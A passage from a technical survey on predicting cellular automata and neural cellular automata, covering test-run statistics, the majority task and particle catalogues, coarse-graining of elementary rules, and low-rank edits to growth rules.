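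The calculation requires independent runs. A thousand readings from one long run don't count as a thousand tests, because each reading depends on the state before it. Every run needs its own noise and update times, and its own starting grid if the claim covers more than one start.

The limit also applies only to runs of the same length. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs lasted 3,000 steps and the risk of failure per step was constant. Three million steps without a failure would limit that risk to about one in a million, which still allows the rule to fail in up to about 63% of million-step runs. The risk may also rise during a run, because damage can build up too slowly to appear in a short one.

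If someone tests 1,000 trained rules and keeps those that pass, some will have passed by luck. A rule that fails in 5% of runs, for example, still has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row. The rules that were kept need to be tested again on new runs that played no part in choosing them.

The 0.3% limit applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled. If 1,000 runs of rule T all used an update probability of 0.5, they would provide no evidence about a probability of 0.3, where islands of errors spread across the whole grid. Drawing the update probability at random for each run, say between 0.3 and 1, would let the sample include such failures. But the limit would then describe the average over that range, and all 1,000 runs may well miss a narrow band of bad settings if fewer than one run in a thousand falls within it on average.

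## Predicting from domains and particles

Passing every test is weak evidence that a rule will work on larger grids unless we also know how it gets its results. Under some rules, the grid soon settles into domains, which are regions filled by one simple pattern, separated by small boundaries called particles. We can then follow the particles instead of every cell. Coarse-graining groups cells into fixed blocks, whereas this description is based on the patterns the rule produces. The fullest example is in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, where Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used a computer search to find rules and then worked out how the best ones function.

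### The majority task

The rules had to solve density classification. A ring of N cells, each 0 or 1, starts in a random configuration, and within 2N steps every cell must take the state that most cells started in. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side, so the rule table has 2⁷ = 128 rows.

The task is trivial for a program that can count the whole ring, but each cell has access to only seven cells. Letting every cell take the majority value of those seven doesn't work, because blocks of 1s and 0s soon form and then stop changing. Crutchfield and colleagues measured this rule's accuracy as zero.

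Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no rule can do the task perfectly on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose a perfect rule exists and each cell sees three neighbours on each side.

1. Suppose the rule sometimes changes the number of 1s, for example by turning a ring of nine cells with five 1s into one with six.
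2. Place 100 copies of those nine cells side by side, add 101 zeros and close the ring. It has 500 ones and 501 zeros, so it should end as all 0s.
3. After one step, each copy has six 1s, except that up to three cells at each end of the row of copies may differ. At least 594 of the 1,001 cells are now 1.
4. A perfect rule must turn this new configuration into all 1s, which is the wrong answer for the original start. Any other change in the number of 1s leads to a similar contradiction.
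5. The rule therefore never changes the number of 1s. But then it can't remove a single 1 from a ring of 0s, so it isn't perfect after all.

The proof also covers random rules and higher-dimensional grids. Chau, Siu and Yan, in *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*, extended the result to more than two states. They point out that the proof suggests getting around the problem by starting with a rule that preserves the number of 1s. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* does this with rules 184 and 232. Rule 184 moves a 1 to the next cell on the right if that cell is 0. After about N/2 steps, the cells around the ring alternate between 0 and 1, except where extra cells of the majority state are left over. Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, then spreads that state around the ring. This always works,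 but something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch the rules.

Bušić and colleagues proved that north-east-centre voting solves the task on an infinite square grid if each cell independently starts as 1 with the same probability, which can be anything other than one half. The less common state forms only finite islands, and each island stays within the rectangle it started in until the rule erases it. For an infinite single row, they had candidate rules and simulations but no proof.

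### What the search found

Crutchfield and colleagues searched the 2¹²⁸ possible tables with a genetic algorithm. It tested 100 tables on 100 starting configurations each and kept the best 20. It made the other 80 by joining the first part of one kept table to the rest of another and flipping about two bits in each result. It repeated this for 100 generations, and the researchers ran the search 300 times.

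In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every start, so they were right about half the time. In 280 runs, the search settled on block-expanding rules. One of these turns the ring to all 1s unless the start contains a run of about eight 0s, which it expands until it fills the ring. Only nine runs produced rules that use particles. The researchers then tested examples of each kind on 10,000 random starts at three sizes:

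| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Block rule 1 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Block rule 2 | 64.3% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| Particle rule 1 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Particle rule 2 | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

One can predict the collapse of the block rules from how they work. In a random ring, a run of at least eight 0s begins just after a given cell with probability 1/512. The chance of finding at least one such run is about 25% with 149 cells and about 86% with 999. On a large ring, such a run is nearly always present whichever state has the majority, so finding one is no longer much evidence about the answer.

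The tests used in the search made this weakness hard to see. They used 149 cells and included many easy starts with a large majority. Block-expanding rules scored about 90% on these tests, while two ancestors of particle rule 1 scored 97% and 98%.

Even on the harder test, scores at 149 cells can be a poor guide to scores at larger sizes. The two particle rules are less than one point apart at 149 cells but almost nine points apart at 999. Another group's rule, found with a different search method, scored 82.8% at 149 cells, about five points more than particle rule 1. At 999 cells it scored 72.3% and no longer led particle rule 1.

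### From the rule table to a catalogue

To explain particle rule 1, Crutchfield and colleagues used a method that Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed as part of a framework called computational mechanics.

1. Find the domains. A regular domain is a set of patterns that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The rule must turn every pattern in the set into another in the set, and the pattern must be able to occur anywhere in the row. Particle rule 1 has three domains: all 0s, all 1s and a checkerboard, 0101….
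2. Prove that the rule preserves them. Here four rows of the table are enough. The entry for 0000000 is 0 and the entry for 1111111 is 1, so uniform regions stay as they are. The entry for 0101010 is 0 and the entry for 1010101 is 1, so every cell in a checkerboard flips, which gives another checkerboard.
3. Filter them out. A small program scans the row, blanks every cell that fits a domain and marks the rest.
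4. List the particles that remain, with their speeds and the results of their collisions.

The catalogue for particle rule 1 has six particles. Negative speeds are to the left.

| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0s | 1s | splits into γ and μ |
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | −1 |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | 1 |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | 3 |
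| δ | checkerboard | 0s | −3 |

One can confirm the speeds from the rule table without running the automaton. In η, for example, 1s on the left meet a checkerboard that begins with 0. The first three checkerboard cells have the neighbourhoods 1110101, 1101010 and 1010101, and the table gives 1 for each. The fourth has the neighbourhood 0101010, for which the table gives 0. The 1s therefore advance three cells in one step, and the new boundary looks the same as the old one. Similar checks confirm the speeds of β, γ, μ and δ.

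The collisions follow a simple pattern. When two particles meet, the domain between them disappears, and the result is whatever boundary belongs between the two outer domains:

- β and γ become η.
- μ and β become δ.
- η and δ become β.
- η and μ disappear, leaving 1s.
- γ and δ disappear, leaving 0s.

The catalogue leaves out collisions of three particles at once.

### Following one decision

Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into one block of 60 ones and one block of 89 zeros. We can ignore the few cells that each boundary occupies.

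1. At the right end of the 1s is a β, which stays still. At the left end is an α, which splits. Its μ moves right through the 1s and its γ moves left through the 0s, with a growing checkerboard between them.
2. The μ has 60 cells to cross and the γ has 89, so μ reaches the β first, at step 60. They become a δ.
3. The checkerboard is now 120 cells wide. The δ moves left at three cells per step, chasing the γ, which moves at one. The gap closes by two cells per step, so δ catches γ at step 120.
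4. Both disappear, and the whole ring is 0, which is correct.

The particles thus compare the lengths of the two blocks by racing across them. With only two blocks, the decision takes two steps for each cell in the shorter block.

Most starts produce more blocks, and local contests between blocks end before larger ones. Suppose a block of 12 0s sits just left of a block of 20 1s, with a long stretch of 1s to the left of the pair and a long stretch of 0s to the right. The γ and μ from the boundary between the two blocks each hit a β, producing an η and a δ, which meet and form a new β. Of these 32 cells, 28 are now 1s, compared with 20 before. In general, if the longer block is less than twice as long as the shorter one, it grows by the difference between their lengths.

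Since these collisions change the number of 1s, the impossibility proof implies that the rule must misclassify some starts. Crutchfield and colleagues found two kinds of mistake. In one kind, the wrong state gains an advantage before the domains have formed. In one run, 48% of the cells started as 1s, but by step 8 the regions of 1s covered 65 cells and the regions of 0s only 44. The particle collisions then correctly favored the state that covered more cells, so the rule gave the wrong answer for the original start.

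In other runs the domains have the right balance, but their arrangement leads to the wrong answer. One ring had 65 cells in regions of 1s and 61 in regions of 0s, but some of the 1s lay in islands that the surrounding 0s cut off one at a time. Such mistakes become more common on larger rings, which is why the rule's accuracy falls from 77.5% to 72.8%.

Particle rule 2's catalogue shows a further weakness. The rule uses a striped domain, 011011…, instead of the checkerboard, and its particles have unequal speeds. A block of 1s shrinks by one cell per step, while a block of 0s shrinks by only half a cell. With just two blocks, the 1s therefore win only if they outnumber the 0s by more than two to one. In one run the ring settled into 85 ones and 64 zeros. The 1s would last 85 steps and the 0s 128, so the 0s won. Particle rule 1, whose speeds are symmetrical, classified the same start correctly.

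### How well the particles predict accuracy

A catalogue could describe a few runs well and still miss something important. *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) therefore presents a model that contains only particles. Hordijk and colleagues ran each rule on 10,000 starts until the row consisted entirely of domains and particles, and recorded which particles appeared and how often. The model generates random arrangements with the same statistics, then calculates each collision from the particles' speeds. In the model, particles have no width, collisions are instantaneous, and only two particles can collide at a time.

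They tested the model on five majority rules from successive stages of one search. They also tested it on five rules for a synchronisation task, in which all cells must end up switching between 0 and 1 together. All the rings had 149 cells.

| Stage | Majority, actual | Majority, predicted | Synchronisation, actual | Synchronisation, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
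| 2 | 51.5% | 52.9% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 74.5% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 100% | 96.0% |

The early majority rules are an easy test because they are about as accurate as always giving the same answer. The later rules are more informative. The prediction for stage 5 was almost exact, but the one for stage 4 was five points too high, which Crutchfield and colleagues attribute to a long-lived temporary domain missing from the catalogue.

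The last two synchronisation rules do better than predicted partly because one of their domains repeats every four cells, so it can't fill a ring of 149. The model doesn't account for this and sometimes predicts that the domain will take over. Some collisions under these rules can also have more than one result, depending on the exact timing, and the model picks among the results at random. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved a limit on how many different results a collision can have in a single row of cells in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*. The limit depends on how much information the particles store.

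The model takes its starting particles from simulation, so it does not predict from the rule table alone. For the stage 5 majority rule, the domains take about 12 steps to form, and the catalogue does not predict what happens during that time. But simulating only these steps takes less computation than a full run, and the particles explain what happens afterward. In a thesis on these models, Hordijk also derived an expression for scaling them to larger rings.

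Agreement on overall accuracy is also a fairly weak test. Cenek (2011) objects in *Information Processing in Two-Dimensional Cellular Automata* that it doesn't show whether the model matches the rule on individual starts. Two systems that are each right 77% of the time could give different answers on up to 46% of starts. A stricter test would use the actual particles from each run to predict the winner, then compare that prediction with the result.

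### Finding domains that are hard to see

The domains of particle rule 1 are easy to see, but elementary rule 18 looks random. Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In its domain, every other cell is 0 and the rest can be 0 or 1. At the next step, each cell between two of the fixed 0s becomes 0, and each fixed 0 becomes the sum of its neighbours modulo 2, as under rule 90. The pattern therefore survives, with the two sets of cells swapping roles.

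Rule 18's particles are the places where two neighboring domains are out of phase. They move like random walkers, and when two meet, both disappear. We can therefore predict from the catalogue that particles will become rarer, but not where any particular one will go.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, describe a way to find domains automatically from recorded runs. They define a cell's history at each step as its current value and all the earlier cell values that could have affected it. Histories belong to the same class if they lead to the same probabilities for everything the cell can later affect. A domain is a region where the class labels repeat regularly in space and time, and a particle is a small break in that regularity. On elementary rules, the results closely matched those of the earlier method.

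This needs much more data on a square grid. With nearest neighbours in a single row, a history of four time steps contains 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 cells, so there are at most 65,536 histories. On a grid with 3×3 neighbourhoods, it contains 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84 cells, so there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible histories, and a recording would contain only a tiny fraction of them.

### Square grids and neural automata

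Cenek tried to extend the particle model to evolved rules for the majority task on a 99×99 grid. In two dimensions, the boundary between two domains is a curve instead of a point. Cenek used statistical filters to find these boundaries, measured how they moved between two moments, and projected that motion forward with a standard method for moving curves.

The projections failed. In one run, a border that had been advancing steadily stopped without hitting anything, apparently because of stray cells nearby that the filter had treated as part of the border. In another, a stretch of border reversed, paused and then moved forward again, seemingly because of a small disordered region within the border.

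A particle in a single row has only a few cells, so while it stays small and the domains around it are regular, it must soon repeat its motion. But a border on a square grid can be hundreds of cells long, and signals can travel along it. Even so, Cenek goes too far in concluding that observed borders cannot yield an accurate model. The evidence comes from a few examples and one way of projecting the borders' motion, and Cenek acknowledges in the thesis that another way of calculating it might work. Cenek also required the shapes of the borders to match, so a rougher model might still predict how often a rule is right. For north-east-centre voting, Bušić and colleagues proved a limit on where every island can go, and they did not need to track its border.

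Nobody seems to have published a full catalogue of domains and particles for a neural automaton. The closest result is from *NCPU*, where the carry in an adder travels from one digit to the next as a wave, taking about 3.5 steps per bit. A carry through eight bits should therefore take about 28 steps. This rate helps predict when an answer will arrive but not how long it will last. Several of the adders lost their answers when they ran for more steps than they were trained on, whereas a domain in Crutchfield's sense would have to persist indefinitely.

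*Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a better candidate for a catalogue, a neural automaton trained on the majority task on a ring. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because the task excludes starts in which the share of 1s is within 0.04 of one half. On a ring of 149 cells, that would remove about two thirds of the random starts that Crutchfield and colleagues used.

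Hidden channels make the method harder to apply, because two regions that look the same may behave differently. Knoester, Goldsby and Adami (2014), in *Leveraging Evolutionary Search to Discover Self-Adaptive and Self-Organizing Cellular Automata*, evolved majority rules whose cells have hidden memory bits. The rules evolved on grids as small as 7×7 cells and often worked on grids many times larger. A catalogue for such a rule would have to define each domain by its hidden bits as well as its visible ones. If the rule is a logic circuit, a solver could check whether it preserves a proposed domain. For a rule with real-valued channels, one would first have to find out whether the states fall into a few clusters.

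Random masking is another obstacle. The checkerboard in particle rule 1 survives because all its cells flip together. If each cell updated with probability 0.5, about half would flip, and the checkerboard would be gone after one step. The four table entries therefore prove the domain stable only under synchronous updating. For a growing NCA, we would need domains that survive every choice of which cells update, or a statistical definition of a domain that allows some disorder.

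## Predicting only large-scale behaviour

Coarse-graining, the alternative to following particles, keeps only part of the information in each block of cells. We can no longer predict every cell, but we may get a simpler rule that predicts the retained information exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary rules in 2004 and published a fuller account in 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

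### Projecting before or after the update

Divide a row into blocks of N cells. A projection P turns each block into one symbol, and several different blocks may share a symbol. Let Φ be the global map of the original rule and Ψ that of a proposed coarse rule. The coarse rule is correct if

P(Φᴺ(c)) = Ψ(P(c)) for every configuration c.

Running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same row of symbols as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. Influence travels exactly one block in N steps, so the coarse rule also needs only a cell and its two neighbours. If this condition holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of coarse steps.

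Only three blocks at a time need checking. Whenever two sets of three blocks have the same three symbols, their middle blocks must also have the same symbol N steps later.

Rule 146 is a good example because it looks random when it runs. A cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three, then replaced 111 with the symbol 1 and each of the other seven blocks with 0. Working backwards gives the coarse rule.

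1. Suppose three cells in a row are all 1 after a step. Their neighbourhoods overlap, so each one begins with the last two cells of the one before.
2. If the first neighbourhood is 100, the second begins with 00 and must be 001. The third then begins with 01, but neither 010 nor 011 produces a 1. Starting with 001 fails one cell sooner.
3. All three neighbourhoods are therefore 111. Three 1s in a row can come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine.
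4. Nine 1s do shrink to seven, five and then three. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

This is rule 128.

The same idea fails with blocks of two. Under rule 146, the middle block of 00 11 00 is 11 after two steps, while the middle block of 10 11 00 is 01. Both starting rows are represented by the symbols 0, 1, 0, so no coarse rule could give the right answer for both.

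With blocks of three, we can predict that every solid run of three or more 1s loses a cell at each end per step, and that no new runs of this length form. This is true for any starting row of any length. The prediction is of limited use for random starts, though, because a block is still 111 after nine steps only if 21 particular cells all started as 1, which is true of about one block in two million. The coarse row is soon almost entirely 0, while the original rule keeps producing its random-looking pattern.

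### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can drop. One kind, irrelevant detail, has no lasting effect on the original automaton. Under rule 110, for example, swapping the block 010110 for 011010 leaves every later row unchanged. The middle four cells of both blocks become 1111 at the next step, and because the blocks have the same two cells at each end, all the other cells also update identically.

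Merging such pairs reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 symbols. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possibilities. The coarse rule still reproduces all of rule 110's long-run behaviour, so that behaviour is just as hard to predict.

Relevant detail changes what happens later, but only below the chosen scale. Rule 90, which replaces each cell with the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2, is an example. Suppose each block of two cells is represented by a symbol, the sum of the two cells modulo 2. After two steps, each cell is the sum modulo 2 of the old values two places to its left and right. Each block's new symbol is therefore the sum modulo 2 of its two neighbours' old symbols, which means the coarse rule is also rule 90.

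The blocks 01 and 10 now share the symbol 1. If we swap one for the other in a row, the new row never agrees with the original again. After 1,024 steps they differ in four cells, about 1,024 places from the swap on either side. But the differing cells always fill whole blocks, and flipping both cells of a block doesn't change its sum, so the two coarse rows stay identical.

The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 also drops relevant detail, which is why the coarse rule can be so much simpler. Replacing one block with another that has the same coarse symbol can cause changes that keep spreading through the original row.

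### Why 240 rules could be coarse-grained

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of each made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They suspected that using larger blocks would produce coarse descriptions of these too.

The total includes many reductions of little use. For example, rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. Suppose each block of five cells is replaced by 1 if it is 01010 and by 0 otherwise. The coarse row is then all 0s after one coarse step, whatever the start. This coarse description is rule 0, which is exact and easy to predict even though rule 110 is universal. It doesn't help determine whether a computation will stop, because the coarse row ends up the same either way.

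The same trick works for all 226 elementary rules that are not surjective, using a pattern with no predecessor as the marked block. In another 14, including rule 90, the next state is the sum modulo 2 of one or more cells in the neighbourhood, or the opposite of that sum. The projection used above for rule 90 works for all 14, which brings the total to 240.

The remaining 16 are exactly the rules for which coarse-graining failed. In each, flipping one of the outer neighbours always flips the result, so every pattern has a predecessor, which one can build cell by cell. Any coarse rule for them would also have to be surjective, which excludes rules 0 and 128.

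Some of the other reductions are more informative. Rule 184, which moves a 1 to the right if the next cell is 0, is a simple model of single-lane traffic. With blocks of two cells and symbols for empty, half full and full, the coarse rule shows where the traffic jams are and how they change. Albert and Culik left some entries open in the rule table of their 14-state universal automaton, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that the cell keeps its state. Blocks of two then reduce to four symbols that never change, which record three kinds of permanent structure in the original.

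Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough. Part of their evidence is that larger blocks are more likely to include a pattern that the rule never produces, but such a pattern guarantees only a reduction to rule 0. In a separate experiment, they excluded most such cases by requiring each of two symbols to cover half the states. The success rate still approached 100% for rules with very regular tables. The connection between this result and large blocks in general remains a conjecture.

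One survey of coarse-graining found no case where it turned a simple rule into a complex one. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that blocks can still behave in a more complex way than the cells inside them. The cells along the row follow rules 36, 37 and 5 in a repeating order. Each of these rules, used alone, soon settles into a fixed or repeating pattern. If the block 100 stands for 0 and 000 stands for 1, three steps of the mixture equal one step of rule 110.

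Unlike a true coarse-graining, this holds only for rows that consist of those two blocks. Most random starts settle into such rows, but noise breaks them up. Noronha estimates that keeping 100 blocks free of errors requires fewer than about 16 flips per million cell updates.

### Whether the coarse symbols can express the question

Before relying on a coarse rule, one should check that the safety question can be expressed in the rule's symbols, meaning that any two configurations with the same symbols have the same answer. If they don't, running the rule for longer won't help.

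Suppose that, for rule 146, the dangerous event is a solid run of five or more 1s. Such a run always contains at least one complete block of three, so if the coarse row has no 1s, there is no dangerous run. A 1 in the coarse row guarantees only three 1s, so the coarse rule can rule out the danger but not confirm it. It usually can't predict whether cell 40 will be alive at step 300, because 000 and 010 have the same symbol.

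A coarse rule with blocks of N cells describes only every Nth step, so it can miss a dangerous state that appears and disappears between those steps. This isn't a problem with rule 146, because a solid run at any step must come from a longer one at the step before.

Satisfying the condition doesn't show that a description is useful. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that merging all states into one is perfectly consistent. They also require a coarse description to improve some attribute, which the user chooses. In one example, they reduce two 450-node networks to nine groups each. All three measures of how well connected the network is improve in one case and get worse in the other.

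A coarse rule can give the wrong answer to a question that seems to fit its symbols. *Renormalized Cellular Intelligence* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cells that must each report whether two hidden numbers have the same sign. Each cell has a noisy reading of only one number, so without communication a cell is right half the time. If the cells average their readings, they can be right up to 62.5% of the time.

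Suppose the two cells are merged into one that holds their average. The average stays the same whether or not the cells communicate, so the coarse rule is exact in both cases. But the merged cell has both readings from the start, so someone using the coarse description would conclude that communication makes no difference.

### Searching for a projection

N two-state cells can form 2ᴺ different blocks, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to assign each block one of two symbols. That gives 65,536 projections for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld could test every two-symbol projection only for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks, they used another method, which merges two blocks and then makes any further mergers the condition requires.

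Magiera and Dzwinel present a much faster algorithm in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (2014). Using it, they found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse description rises strongly with block size. This is expected, because every rule that isn't surjective reduces to rule 0 once the blocks are large enough.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, search for a projection from one given rule to another by assigning symbols one block at a time. Suppose we want to reduce rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two, and we try the symbol 0 for 00 and 1 for 01. Under rule 196, the middle block of 00 01 00 is still 01 after two steps, so rule 192 would have to turn 010 into 1, but it turns 010 into 0. The search can drop every projection that begins with these two choices. In other cases, the choices so far determine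 the symbol of another block, which saves more work.

For blocks of four, this cut the number of comparisons from 16.7 billion to about 80 million. Song and Grochow covered all pairs of elementary rules up to blocks of seven on a laptop and found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six. The amount of work depended heavily on the order of choices. For one pair of rules, starting with a different block cut it from 1.35 million comparisons to 60.

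Twenty rules, the original 16 plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, still had no coarse description at these sizes. The last four reduce to rule 0 with larger blocks because they aren't surjective. Their tables contain three or five 1s, and a surjective elementary rule must have exactly four. Dzwinel and Magiera (2015) titled a paper *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but Song and Grochow still list the status of the original 16 as an open question. They know of no method for proving that no block size gives a reduction between two given rules.

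A trained logic circuit has too many possible projections to try them all. With eight bits per cell, a block of 2×2 cells has 2³² states, and a projection has to assign a symbol to each. Someone therefore has to propose a projection based on the question they want to answer. A SAT solver can then look for two neighbourhoods of blocks that have the same symbols but lead to different symbols. If it proves that there are none, the projection is valid.

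### Noise and random updates

The condition assumes that every update follows the rule exactly. Suppose instead that each cell under rule 90 has a 1% chance of flipping at every step. With blocks of two, any of six possible flips during the two steps can reverse a block's symbol, so about 6% of predictions one coarse step ahead are wrong. That share rises to 17% for blocks of four and 36% for blocks of eight. Edlund and Nilsson Jacobi (2011), in *Renormalization of cellular automata and self-similarity*, show that any error rate above zero destroys the large-scale structure of elementary rules that, like rule 90, reduce exactly to themselves.

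If the updates are random by design, as in a growing NCA, the coarse rule has to predict probabilities. Any two configurations with the same row of symbols must then have the same probability of leading to each possible next row. *Software in the natural world* (2024) discusses this property, called lumpability, and several related properties. One of the weaker ones can hold while a system stays in its usual long-run state but fail when something pushes it out of that state. If an automaton has to repair damage, a coarse description with only this weaker property could fail during the repair, when someone needs it.

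### Learned descriptions of neural automata

When channels are real-valued, there is no finite list of blocks to search, so researchers train a network to find the coarse variables. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) did this for the Game of Life, compressing each 3×3 block into one coarse cell and every two steps into one. The researchers trained one version on patterns with two gliders and tested it on patterns with three. Such a network's predictions are approximate and lack the guarantee that an exact projection provides.

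For a growing NCA, the visible colours are an obvious choice of coarse variables, but they leave out the hidden channels. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) describes a method that starts with the quantities of interest and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to find extra variables that supply the missing information. The current values of both sets together should then be enough to predict their future values. The method is for physical systems with many interacting parts, but starting from the quantities of interest would also suit a safety question about an NCA.

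Wu and colleagues tested coarse descriptions of five trained neural automata. Each automaton had a 32×32 grid with eight numbers, or channels, per cell. About a fifth of the cells received a noisy signal from a hidden target, and after 32 updates the average of two channels over the grid gave the target's estimated location. The researchers kept the weights fixed and tried three smaller descriptions, each of which had to preserve both the estimates and the benefit of communication between cells.

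The first description averaged each 2×2 block, which let information pass between the four cells even with communication switched off, much as in the example of the two merged cells. The second kept the cells separate but stored only four numbers for each, and the third stored five. All three failed the full set of tests.

In the third, the largest one-step error averaged about 0.06, above the limit of 0.05. The location estimates moved by an average of 8.6% of the grid's diagonal with communication and 8.3% without, although the limit for the two combined was 5%. Communication still clearly improved the estimates, so a test of that benefit alone would not have detected this movement.

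The errors arose because the omitted numbers, which don't directly affect the current estimate, still affect later updates. The researchers chose the limits themselves rather than taking them from a practical application. The three failures don't rule out an adequate description. Even a successful description of this kind would not have reduced the computation needed for prediction, because every step still ran the original network at all 1,024 cells.

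## Predicting the effect of a change to the rule

Proofs, tests and coarse descriptions of a trained rule apply to one set of weights. When people edit those weights, train the rule further or move to a network of a different size, they need to know what the collective will do now. In September 2026, Hartl, Montero and colleagues showed in *On Growth and Form, and Function* that one can predict the effect of some edits without knowing what any cell computes.

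In 1917 the biologist D'Arcy Thompson drew a grid over a picture of one fish, deformed the grid and obtained the shape of another species. Researchers later took up his idea and asked which change to a growth rule would stretch the grown figure in the same way.

### Low-rank adaptation

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. Ordinary retraining can change every entry separately. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

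W′ = W + βAB.

If the layer has n inputs and m outputs, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. Here r is the rank, and β sets the strength of the edit. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form an adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on adapting large models, credits the method to Hu and colleagues and notes that one can merge the product into W afterwards, so running the edited network takes no more computation than running the original.

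At rank one, B is a single row and A is a single column. The edit adds one weighted sum of the layer's inputs to all the outputs in fixed proportions. The automata in this study have 96 inputs from 32 channels, 96 hidden units and 32 outputs. A rank-one edit to both layers therefore has (96 + 96) + (96 + 32) = 320 adjustable numbers, or 2.6% of the network's 12,416 parameters. It can still change all 12,288 weights, so a low-rank edit isn't necessarily small or local.

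### Stretching a grown figure

Hartl and colleagues first trained a shared base network together with 120 rank-16 adapters, one for each emoji. Adding an emoji's adapter to the base gives an automaton that grows that emoji. They then froze the automaton for a blue fish, 37 cells wide and 37 high, and trained two rank-one adapters on top of it, one for width and one for height. The targets were 25 stretched or shrunken fish, one for each combination of width and height chosen from 25, 31, 37, 43 and 49 cells.

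For a target width w, the strength of the width adapter is

β = β₀ log(w/37),

where β₀ is a constant. A width of 37 gives β = 0 and leaves the rule unchanged. Equal steps in β should multiply the width by equal factors, so doubling the strength that widens the fish by 20% should widen it by 44%. The researchers chose this formula in advance, and training found weight changes that fit it.

They tested widths and heights from 15 to 57 cells, with 16 random runs for each combination. Measured in β, this range is about twice as long as the one used in training. The fish still matched the intended proportions beyond the trained sizes. Training had stretched only the blue fish, but the same two adapters also stretched a green lizard, a red fire extinguisher and another fish, largely preserving their internal features. Changing width and height together is a more meaningful test on these other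 figures, because the blue fish's training already included such combinations.

Pixel-by-pixel error depended mostly on the size of the figure, so the researchers relied on LPIPS, a perceptual score that compares the features an image-recognition network extracts from two pictures. They mapped the score's average and spread over all the sizes but set no threshold for failure, so their claim that the adapters are "universal" is based on similar scores for a few figures rather than a success rate. Someone who needs a lizard exactly 50 cells wide would also have to measure its width.

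### Directions among 25,000 automata

The researchers then kept the base frozen and trained about 25,000 more rank-16 adapters, for emojis from nine design sets. They analyzed the adapters with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of points varies most. Position along the first direction correlated with the figure's width at −0.71, and position along the second correlated with its height at −0.73. The first direction therefore accounts for about half of the variation in width, and the second for about half of the variation in height. Each direction's correlation with the other measurement was below 0.1.

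When the researchers added the first direction to the weights of an automaton that grows a cowboy hat, the hat became narrower, and adding the second direction made it shorter. These results suggest that the directions control size, which correlation alone would not show. The researchers found two more directions by subtracting the average weights of one group of automata from those of another.

| Direction | Main effect | Other effects |
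|---|---|---|
| First two principal components | Change width and height | Also change brightness |
| OpenMoji designs minus the rest | Adds that set's dark outline | Also shrinks the figure |
| Figures with two matching parts minus the rest | Splits a figure in two | Reversing it merges split figures but can lose detail |

These directions cover only broad features. Reproducing a particular automaton's figure accurately took thousands of principal components.

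Attempts to add repair failed more clearly. None of these automata had trained on damaged figures. The researchers first took an automaton that could not repair itself and trained an adapter on top of it with damage, but this did not help significantly. They then trained a new adapter with damage directly on the shared base, and the resulting automaton grew the same figure and repaired it better. The cosine between this adapter's weight change and that of the ordinary adapter was close to zero. When the researchers added the difference between the two weight changes to an automaton for another figure, that automaton largely stopped working. The same kind of subtraction had produced a working direction for outlines, so the method has to be tested for each new effect.

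### Knowing an effect without its mechanism

One can predict that a certain setting of the width adapter will make the lizard a third wider, and growing the lizard confirms it, but this does not explain how the cells at the edge stop growing in the right place. The trained width direction and the one found among the 25,000 automata both change the width, even though they are nearly perpendicular (their cosine is only about 0.1). The effect of an edit therefore does not identify the mechanism behind it.

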